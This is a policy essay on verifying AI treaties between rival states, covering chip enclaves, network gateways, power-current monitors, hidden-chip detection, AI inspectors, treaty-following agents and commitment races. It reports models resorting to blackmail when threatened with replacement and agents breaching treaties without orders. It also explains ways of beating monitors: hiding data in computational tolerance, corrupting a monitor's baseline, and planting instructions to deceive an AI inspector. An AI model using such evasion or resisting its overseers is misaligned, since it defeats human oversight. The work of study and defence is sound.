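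The problem is older than AI. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. With AI, even a list of chip locations is sensitive, since armed forces that depend on the chips won't want a rival to know where the chips are. The trade-off between verification and secrecy is milder if inspectors learn only what bears on the treaty, or if the rival's spies already know the rest.

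In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

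Daley expects AI to make this kind of bargaining harder. If A fears spying, it withholds data. B then becomes less sure of A and asks for more access, which adds to A's fear. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden training run may also infer from the same records how A's laboratories schedule their experiments. B could also apply improved software to stored records years later. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let A check what B collected, kept and passed on. It is still a conjecture that such systems can work against a hostile state.

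### Repeating a sample of the work

Cryptography lets A commit to a record without revealing it. A gives B a fingerprint of each file its data centre uses or produces, including the model weights, inputs and outputs. B later picks some records at random. A supplies the originals to a secure computer, which checks that they match the fingerprints, runs the declared model on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If A used a different model from the one it declared, the outputs should differ.

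B has to repeat only a small part of the work. If A misreports one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>) of finding a false one, however many records there are. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give this calculation in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. But if only one record in a million is false, B needs about 3.2 million checks for the same chance.

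The method shows that A's reported work happened as described, but not that A's chips did nothing else. It also requires a computer that both sides trust with A's secrets. Rounding differences between chips are also a problem, as they are when inspectors repeat an AI's training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a protocol for customers who want to check an AI company's work, accepts results within a set tolerance.

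The checks can also come too late. Daley points out that B gets no warning if it discovers a banned training run only after A has finished and copied the model.

### Sealed chips

The secure computer could be a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot read. The chip uses a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a statement of what code it has loaded, and B can check the signature from abroad. If both sides have approved the code, B knows what is processing A's data without seeing the data, and A knows that only the approved result will come out.

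Some leading AI chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, already have this feature, so Harack and colleagues think a rapid start is possible. But both sides have to trust the chip and everyone involved in making it. Nvidia did not intend the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and A would have physical access to the chips because they would be in its own buildings. If A extracted a key, it could sign false statements.

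B cannot rule out tampering by looking inside the chips, because that would destroy them. Taking apart a random sample, as in split and choose, is also limited because B cannot prove that two chips are identical, and a single altered chip might expose the data of a whole group.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second processor with a fully open design. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read all data and instructions passing in either direction. A tamper-proof case would enclose both chips. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

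Guarantee processors in different cases could combine their records. A could then prove that it had trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the actual number. The devices could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking large training runs until several states approved them.

With this design, B has to trust the guarantee processor and the case instead of the maker of the AI chip. B also has to trust the factories that produce the processor and case, which all parties would need to monitor. The case must also resist attack by the state that owns it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security and the complexity of their rules.

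### Guarding the building

Harack and colleagues estimate that building new features into AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design the chips and then produce enough of them to matter. Devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused effort. Network monitors and sensors don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides can use older kinds of chip they can inspect or make together.

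Harack and colleagues propose that A and B check A's data centre together. Both sides confirm what equipment it contains and how it is connected, then monitor the entrances and the hardware with cameras and other sensors. Either secure enclaves or devices on the network record fingerprints of A's work. The sensitive checks take place in another data centre on neutral ground, which both sides build and guard, and only the results leave it. A brings its encrypted records there, and B brings its tests, which it keeps secret so that A can't train its AI to pass them.

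If the two sides cannot agree on a fingerprinting device, each could install its own and compare the results. They could also publish the designs and pay anyone who finds a flaw.

Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make such a system practical, but they doubt that any civilian AI data centre could yet withstand a serious attack by a state with skilled hackers. The system can apply only rules that software can test. It may also be impossible to verify the data an AI sends and receives if it uses the internet while it works.

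Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that does not need a processor that both sides trust. It covers every data cable between A's data centre and the outside world.

1. B's device calculates fingerprints of the data that passes, and only these fingerprints may travel on to B.
2. An optical splitter gives A a copy of everything sent to B, so A can confirm that no secrets are leaving. The splitter only divides a beam of light, so it has no electronics to rig.
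3. The gateway overwrites parts of each message where A could hide a code, such as arbitrary identification numbers. It uses random numbers that A and B generate together.
4. The gateway holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so A can't signal through their timing.

A could still run a secret project inside the building, but the gateway would make it hard to get the results out. The largest remaining leak is through the AI's own answers. If inspectors have to tolerate small differences when they repeat a calculation, A can use those differences to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte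 model in under three days.

Making calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for this in 2026. But A might still bypass the gateway by using a hidden radio or sending signals through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. They have simulated the gateway in software, but it still needs testing in practice.

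A simpler device measures how much electric current a chip draws. Training and ordinary use leave different patterns, so B could look for training that A has not declared. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and recognised it about 97 per cent of the time, but one caught only 43 per cent of cases when training was disguised in a way it hadn't seen before. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current drawn during permitted work only and flagged anything that looked different.

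On one Nvidia H200 chip, this monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But its alarm level is set from a recording of permitted work, which A can corrupt. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording, the monitor completely missed one form of disguised training. It gave no sign of a fault and still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Kimpson also used a small model and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the monitor.

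### Chips that nobody has declared

Monitors in one data centre can't show that A has no other data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that verification will fail first at finding hidden chips. They think governments could keep control of chips in monitored buildings, by cutting the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, only ASML makes the machines needed to print them, and three companies make the specialised memory.

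Chips that already exist are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI identified the buildings housing 15 per cent of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

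Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller ones may look like ordinary buildings. If a violation takes 100,000 chips in one place, A will struggle to hide it. But A might be able to divide the work among 20 sites of 5,000 chips, each below the satellite limit. And if better methods cut the number of chips needed to 1,000, B has to find a site a tenth the size that satellites reliably detect.

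The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has proposed a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would check compliance by finding and tracking chips and monitoring how their owners use them. MIRI's report on verification, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), gives visits to data centres by inspectors as the low-technology option. These visits could begin immediately, but the inspectors would need access.

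B could also use a chip's response time to check its location. B sends the chip a coded question that can be answered only with the chip's secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. But if A has copied the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. The method also reveals roughly where A keeps its chips, which A may want to hide.

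### How the methods fit together

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. A full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so the others would provide backup.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Give the clearest view of what the chips do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and existing chips may need replacing |
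| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with repeated calculations | Can be added to existing chips | Probably need separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, and ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie without detection |
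| National intelligence | May not need the other side's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They drew on 18 expert interviews and found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, but many of the technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

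Several independent layers of verification can be more reliable together than any one of them alone. If three layers each have a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 6.4 per cent. But failures are often related. If A runs a secret data centre, the network taps and power meters in its declared buildings will all miss it, however many there are. Whistleblowers and spies matter most in this case.

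Their value depends on how many people the secret project needs. If 200 people know about it and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18 per cent. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so this protection will probably weaken.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

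An AI inspector could read everything, report only whether A had complied, and then be erased. It could therefore have far more access than A would give a person from B, who could not be made to forget a secret.

Cryptographers can already calculate an answer from secret data without revealing the data, but their methods are impractical for many complicated tasks. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov et al., 2025) argues that a capable AI model could sometimes act as a trusted third party instead, provided that everyone trusts it to do the task properly, it keeps no memory of what it has read, and strict controls limit what information can leave.

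Such an inspector could make judgments that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether A's research records describe a weapons project. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running these models inside secure enclaves. The enclave would keep the inputs secret and provide evidence of which computation it ran.

A similar arrangement could help people sell inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once the investor has seen it, the inventor has nothing left to sell. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) suggest that the two send AI agents to negotiate inside an enclave. The inventor's agent can reveal everything, because the investor cannot take the idea without paying. If the agents reach a deal, the enclave releases the agreement to the inventor and investor. The same method could also work for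 DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs, which disclose military secrets only to a partner committed to the bargain.

Stephenson and colleagues allow for mistakes by the agents. A budget cap stops the investor's agent from paying far too much, and a minimum price stops the inventor's agent from selling too cheaply. In their model, these safeguards preserve most of the benefit. But an enclave can fully protect a secret only up to a certain value, and above that the inventor does better to reveal only part of the idea. A state's most important military secrets might be worth far more than that, and a rival could spend enormous sums on breaking the enclave.

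Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if B can ask enough questions. B could ask whether A has more than 500,000 chips and, if the answer is no, whether it has more than 250,000, and so on. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty are enough to identify one number among a million. The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often B can ask them.

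### Who checks the inspector?

If A builds the inspector, B will suspect a backdoor. If they build it together, they face all the difficulties of secure joint construction. They may be able to avoid both problems by having B supply the inspector, since B needs to trust its judgment, while A mainly needs to know that it can't leak secrets. A could make sure that only "yes" or "no" leaves the sealed room, at a fixed time, without having to understand how B's AI works.

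B's inspector could still accuse A falsely, so A would need a way to appeal, perhaps to a second inspector from a neutral country. Harack and colleagues consider bringing in people when automated checks are inconclusive, but those people would see some of the secrets. A could also try to deceive B's inspector by planting instructions in its own records, since language models sometimes follow instructions in the documents they read.

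Harack and colleagues hope that mutual checking could help answer the question of who checks the people doing the checking. Both sides would review the code that runs inside the enclave and test each other's software without seeing its secret parts. This works only if the enclave is secure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) examines how AI negotiators respond to evidence about whether their enclave is safe. An agent that is too trusting could reveal secrets in an unsafe enclave, while one that is too suspicious could withhold information both sides need for a deal.

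An AI inspector also has to be capable of answering the question it is given. It could compare a training record with the rules, but full access alone would not let it predict what another AI will do in a crisis.

### What exists, and how long the rest might take

By mid-2026 several groups had moved from designs to early tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of H200 chips and repeats their work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Kimpson's experiment in November used a single chip hosted by Amodo. None of these small tests shows how the methods would work across a large data centre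 run by a hostile state.

Verification is central to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China regulate advanced AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the scenario, the two countries track 98.5 per cent of AI chips through audited data centres called "whitesites". The summary estimates that the verification technology will take one to two years to develop, and assumes that it will be ten years before anyone can assemble enough untracked computing power.

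By Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips worldwide, the untracked 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000, or 30 times as many as in the smallest data centre that satellites reliably find. A secret project of that size would gain little on a rival still using millions of chips, but it could overtake one that had switched its chips off.

Whether each side can check the other also depends on how much computing a superintelligence would need. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement considered the case where researchers found an extremely efficient method and both governments knew about it. Each could then secretly run many superintelligences. Plan A includes attempts to slow the discovery of such methods, but a ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a new method can exist in a few people's heads.

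## Can rivals who keep control of their own AIs still bind them?

Even if B could confirm which AI A is running, A could change that AI the next day. In 2019 Dai pointed out that a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction from its overseers, therefore seemingly cannot merge with an AI that accepts no correction or accepts it from somebody else. Because Dai expected AIs that can merge to outcompete those that cannot, this was a reason for pessimism about some approaches to AI safety.

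If A and B merge their AIs, they must decide who may correct the compromise agent. If only A may, A can order it to spend B's resources on A's goals, so B will refuse to merge. If either may, whoever gives the first order takes everything. If neither may, both lose the control that corrigibility was supposed to preserve. The remaining option is an agent that A and B can change only together.

### Promises that can be withdrawn

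A milder version of the problem affects every commitment a principal makes through an AI. Suppose A's AI will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when B's does, but B thinks A will override it and defect with probability *r*. B expects 3(1 − *r*) from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if *r* is below two thirds. B can therefore accept a fairly unreliable promise when the stakes are low. If B's payoff from being betrayed were −100 instead of 0, *r* would have to be below about 2 per cent.

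A will choose when to override its AI, but this calculation treats an override as a random event. A has most reason to override when a betrayal would gain it the most, which may also be when it would hurt B the most. B is safer if an override is slow and visible. Treaties often provide similar protection by requiring notice before a party withdraws. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which gave the Soviet Union's successors time to prepare. If A's AI took 30 days to change, and B learned of the change on the first day, B could stop cooperating before A gained anything. A would give up only the power to change its AI quickly and in secret. But 30 days would not be enough if B needed a year to rebuild weapons it had destroyed under the agreement.

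A can also keep some kinds of control without weakening its promise. If a treaty only forbids things, such as attacks on power grids, A can switch off its AI at any time, because an AI that is off can't carry out an attack. But if the treaty obliges A to share the income from its AI, A could stop paying by switching the AI off. Retraining the AI threatens both kinds of treaty, as does replacing it with one that doesn't obey the treaty.

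### An AI that refuses to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI that loyally carries out its principal's instructions except where they would breach a treaty the principal has signed and named. The proposal adapts an earlier one by Cullen O'Keefe and others for AI agents that obey domestic law.

The exception covers both the goal of an order and the means of achieving it. Suppose a treaty forbids breaking into the other side's government networks. If A orders its agent to break into the network of B's foreign ministry, the agent refuses. If A orders it to prepare for trade talks, the agent does so because the goal is lawful, but it will not hack into the ministry's email to find out B's lowest price. In every other respect it serves A. Unlike an enforcer AI, it does not have to punish A for giving a forbidden order or tell B about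 it.

The article argues that states will need something like this because of what it calls "loyal-but-lawless" agents. These would serve their government faithfully but break its treaties whenever that seemed useful, even without orders. B could not tell whether A had ordered a breach or A's agent had acted on its own, and B might assume the worst each time. A government that intended to keep its word would then struggle to prove it.

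Officials also break treaties without orders, but they face restraints that such an agent would not. Some refuse on moral grounds, and others leak to the press. They may fear foreign sanctions, prosecution, or the end of their careers if a new government takes a different view. An AI agent may also be better at hiding what it did and for whom. Experiments cited in the article found that people behaved less honestly when they could delegate a task to an AI, and that machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. If AI agents replace officials who might have exposed violations, a refusal built into the agents could restore part of that protection.

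The proposal could also ease the transparency–security trade-off. B would need to know that A's agents will follow the treaty, but it would not have to see the orders A gives them or the work they do, as an inspector who reads everything would. However, current methods cannot reliably establish what A's agents will do.

#### Reading the treaty

Many words in treaties can be interpreted in different ways, so the agent needs rules for reading them. It could follow the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which require a reader to interpret the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If the meaning is still unclear, the record of the negotiations can help. Alternatively, the parties could write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up a body to settle disputes.

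Suppose a treaty bans AI "designed to attack electricity networks", and A asks its agent to train a model that finds weaknesses in A's own grid so that engineers can repair them. The model would have the same skills as a weapon. An agent that considers the treaty's purpose might agree to the task, while one that considers mainly the model's abilities might refuse. A would also have a motive to train its agent to resolve every doubt in A's favour. The agent would then follow the treaty as A reads it, so B would have to check how the agent interprets the text as well as whether it obeys. The two sides could agree on the right answers to a set of hard cases, but A could train its agent to answer only those cases correctly.

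A tribunal could settle disputed readings of the agreement, though perhaps not as fast as the agents act. If A's agents made a million decisions a day and one in a thousand raised a real doubt, there would be 1,000 cases a day. The tribunal would have to rule on whole categories of cases, and until it ruled, the agents would have to refuse or wait.

#### Who answers for a breach

The paper argues that if a treaty-following agent breaches the treaty, the state that deployed it should be held responsible. Its preferred approach is to interpret existing rules on state responsibility as covering AI agents. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, completed these rules in 2001, and they already make a state responsible for its officials, even when an official exceeds instructions. The paper rejects the more radical idea of making the agents legal persons as unnecessary and possibly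 harmful.

The article argues that the scheme could work even if states left the question of responsibility open, but would work better if they settled it. Clear responsibility would take away A's excuse that nobody ordered the breach and would entitle B to respond, for instance by suspending some of its own obligations. But it would also give B legal grounds to retaliate against A if a third country hijacked one of A's agents and staged a breach.

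#### The conceded hurdles

The article acknowledges technical problems, including hijacking, in which attackers can hide instructions in the material an agent reads or fake the credentials it relies on. Developers also find it hard to build AI that reliably obeys any fixed set of constraints. In tests, leading models threatened with replacement have resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, often despite direct orders not to, and an agent that disobeys its own principal under pressure can't be trusted to obey a treaty.

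States would also have to decide which agents the treaty covers. If it covers only those in the armed forces, A could give a forbidden task to an agent in its trade ministry. If it covers every agent the state uses, A could still give the task to a private company's agent. The article leaves private companies' agents for later work and takes no position on what such a treaty should contain.

The article expresses hope that states could use the method to make nearly irrevocable promises to share the benefits of AI. Dai's problem applies here too, because as long as A can retrain its agents at will, it can remove their loyalty to the treaty. The promise becomes hard to revoke only if A gives up that power, or if B can check every update before A installs it.

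### Refuse, enforce or merge

A treaty-following AI, an enforcer AI and a merger would take different amounts of control away from the rivals.

| | Treaty-following AIs | Enforcer AI | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side must verify | Every powerful AI the rival uses follows the treaty, and still does after each update | The shared AI is the one they agreed to build, and it can detect and deter breaches | The compromise agent is the one they agreed to build, and the rival has handed over everything |
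| What control each principal keeps | All of it, except the power to order a breach or remove the constraint | Control of its own AIs, but not of the enforcer | None, or a share in joint control |
| What happens if an AI is flawed | One side may breach the treaty, but the other still has its own AIs | The enforcer may punish the innocent or miss breaches | No independent AI remains to resist or repair the damage |

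The arrangement in the first column needs the most checking, because A may have millions of agents and update them every week. The other two need one very thorough check of a single system, but a mistake in that check would do far more harm. Suppose any AI has a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If A and B each run their own treaty-following system, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or nearly 10 per cent, and the chance that both are is 0.25 per cent. With a single merged AI, there is a 5 per cent chance that both sides depend entirely on a flawed system. Separate systems therefore fail more often but are less likely to fail both sides at once. That advantage shrinks if both sides use the same training methods, because their systems are then likely to share flaws.

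Treaty-following AI also does least to deter a determined cheat. It can decline to help with a breach, but A could still use a different AI or people instead. An enforcer could respond to the breach, and a merger would leave A with no resources to cheat with, provided A had really transferred them all.

### Changing the AI only by mutual consent

If A and B build a shared AI, they could set it up so that nobody can change it without both sides' consent. With existing technology, each side can hold its own cryptographic key, and the AI's hardware can reject any update not signed with both keys. This would answer part of Dai's objection, because the AI would remain corrigible, though only to A and B together.

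A shared AI of this kind would have to resist A whenever A tried to correct it alone. Safety researchers usually try to remove any tendency to resist human correction. Here the developers would have to make the AI resist correction by either government alone but accept it from both together. The AI might also have to decide who speaks for A, for example after a coup or a disputed election.

A veto also lets a party block repairs. Suppose the AI has a flaw that favours B, and fixing it would benefit A by 10 and harm B by 2. B will refuse unless A pays it at least 2, and under Nash's rule A would pay 6. If A has nothing to offer, or the two argue for too long over the payment, the flaw stays. Adding parties makes this worse, because all of them must approve the repair. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of approving a change, two parties will both approve it 81 per cent of the time,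 but ten will all approve it only 35 per cent of the time.

One remedy would be to require both signatures to change the AI but only one to shut it down. Either side could then stop a malfunctioning AI at once. But the stronger side could also switch off a working AI when it decided to attack, so the agreement would protect the weaker side only as long as the stronger one wanted it to. It would help to let either government suspend the AI only for a limited time, say 30 days, and to keep everything the AI had locked away, such as weapons or deposits, locked during that time. Where the AI runs would still be a problem, because a government whose soldiers can enter the data centre may be able to change the AI without the other's signature.

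### Time to think

Corrigibility leaves the final decisions with people, so its value depends on those people having time to decide well. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that humanity should spend a long period, which they call the long reflection, working out what it values before it makes choices it cannot undo. An overseer with an obedient AI could in principle take as long as necessary, and correct the AI whenever the overseer's views improved.

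Competition takes that time away. If both sides' AI capacity doubles every year and A stops for six months to think, A ends up with about 70 per cent of B's capacity. Both sides will therefore be reluctant to stop, and they will also delegate more. An official who spends five minutes on each proposal can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so if A's agents produce 10,000 proposals a day, the official can read fewer than one in a hundred. The agents may obey every instruction, but most instructions will amount to approving what the agents suggested. An overseer in a hurry is also more vulnerable to a rival's propaganda.

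This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side would rather both reflect than both hurry, but each gains by hurrying, whatever the other does. A binding agreement to slow down would in theory fix this. *Treaty-Following AI* includes limits on AI agents carrying out uncontrollably rapid AI research among its examples of possible treaty terms. If both sides' agents refused to exceed the limit, neither government would fall behind by taking time to think.

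However, the rivals have to negotiate this agreement before it gives them any time. Take the earlier example of 100 disputed units, where A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and the Nash split is 60–40. Suppose A's AI is improving faster, so that in six months A's chance will be 0.7 and the split 70–30. If B spends those six months studying the terms, it loses 10 of its 40 units. B therefore has reason to sign quickly, with little time to consider the terms, while A has reason to stall.

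The terms will also contain whatever mistakes the negotiators make. Suppose both governments sign a binding treaty that classes all AI systems as equipment, and A concludes ten years later that some of them can suffer. Without the treaty, A could change how it treats its own AIs, but now it might need B's consent, and B might refuse because it profits from the clause.

Rivals could reduce both risks by agreeing first on the pace of AI development and later on everything else. A temporary limit on pace requires far fewer judgements about what matters than a division of the world's resources does, so hurried negotiators have less to get wrong. But even a temporary limit preserves somebody's lead. B might object that A would be reflecting from a position of strength, and the bargaining over terms would begin again. Leaders might also use the extra time to secure their own hold on power instead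 of reflecting. So binding agreements could protect time for reflection that rivals would otherwise lose, but rivals would already need to have reflected to write a good first agreement.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither has bound its AI systems to any commitment. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to Washington produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*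 (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Trump was less keen on limits. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that during the September visit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, looking ahead to the next summit, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

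Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's appeal for human control but no military pledge. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi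 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

A channel for incidents needs no enforcement, because neither side gains by letting an accident turn into a war. The military pledge does, because B cannot tell from outside whether an officer in A's command studied a target for an hour or approved a list of 500 targets with one click. Trump gave Xi a different kind of assurance in Shenzhen, one that expires when either man leaves office. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes him telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

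The insistence on human control also limits which kinds of binding AI the two governments could accept. An enforcer AI that used weapons against a treaty-breaker without human approval would violate the pledge Bessent described. A treaty-following AI would fit the pledge more easily, because a person would still have to approve any attack and the AI could only refuse to take part.

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne, Bessent sees American laboratories' lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That view leaves little room for an agreement that would limit the lead.

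More than 1,100 employees of AI companies want the United States to go further. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, they asked it to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is evidence of support inside the industry for developing these tools, which governments would need before they could promise each other to slow down.

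### "The other side will cheat"

Many opponents of an AI treaty expect the other side to sign it and then break it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to want a treaty would also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each side would therefore have an enormous incentive to break out of the agreement, and would know that the other did too.

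The critics have some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret germ-weapons programme. But that treaty had no inspections, so the case is weaker evidence about agreements with strong verification.

Supporters of arms control also reply that a treaty can survive some cheating, as long as the cheat cannot win before the other side finds out. During the debate over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for a response. Suppose a secret AI project would need 18 months to give A a decisive advantage, B has a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month, and B needs six months to respond. B must discover the project within 12 months, and has about a 72 per cent chance of doing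 so (1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>). If better methods cut the project to nine months, B has only three months to find it, and the chance falls to 27 per cent.

Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strongest when AI can improve very quickly on few chips. A limit on the pace of development would help if it also slowed secret projects, for example by keeping most chips in monitored buildings. But refusing to sign carries the dangers of racing that Katzke and Futerman describe. If each side prepares to break out because it expects the other to, each will also take the other's preparations as proof that it was right.

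Treaty-following AI answers only part of the objection. It could prevent breaches that an agent or a junior official might commit without the leadership's approval, which would leave B with fewer false alarms to interpret. But a government that had decided to cheat would give the work to an AI the treaty did not cover, and B would again have to look for hidden chips.

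## Could agreements that cannot be broken make things worse?

Unbreakable agreements could make things worse, because an AI that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a threat. Suppose B demands 10 units of a resource from A and threatens to destroy 30 of A's units if A refuses. B would lose 5 units by attacking and gain nothing, so A might expect B to back down. But if B lets a program decide, and A can read that the program will attack after any refusal, A does better to hand over the 10 units than to lose 30.

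A can protect itself by committing first to a program that never pays. If B sees this, it has no reason to make the threat, because carrying it out would lose B 5 units and gain it nothing. But if both commit before either has read the other's program, A's program refuses to pay and B's program attacks, so A loses 30 units and B loses 5.

### The race to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compared this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

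*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives payoffs for a similar game in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. The table shows A's payoff first.

| | B demands the desert | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A demands the desert | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country wants to do the opposite of what the other does, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If A can show that it will demand the desert whatever happens, B does best to yield.

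Now suppose there is a delay before each country sees what the other has locked in. If A locks in a demand and B has not, B will see the demand and yield, so A gets 2. If B has already locked in a demand, they fight and A gets −3. If A waits, it gets 0 when B has already locked in a demand, and otherwise they settle for 1 each. Locking in is better for A if it thinks there is less than a one in four chance that B has already done so. At one in ten, locking in is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and waiting is worth 0.9. Both countries can make this calculation before either sees what the other has done, so both can lock in demands and end up at war.

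An AI that commits early also commits before it has thought much. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet years later, neither can back down, and they fight over a small difference between two reasonable standards.

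Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent AIs may fail to foresee this problem and choose better commitments. Each AI gains by binding itself while its rival is still deciding, so it may commit before it is wise enough to choose well. People rarely face this danger because they can't bind themselves at will. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to make such a threat irrevocable.

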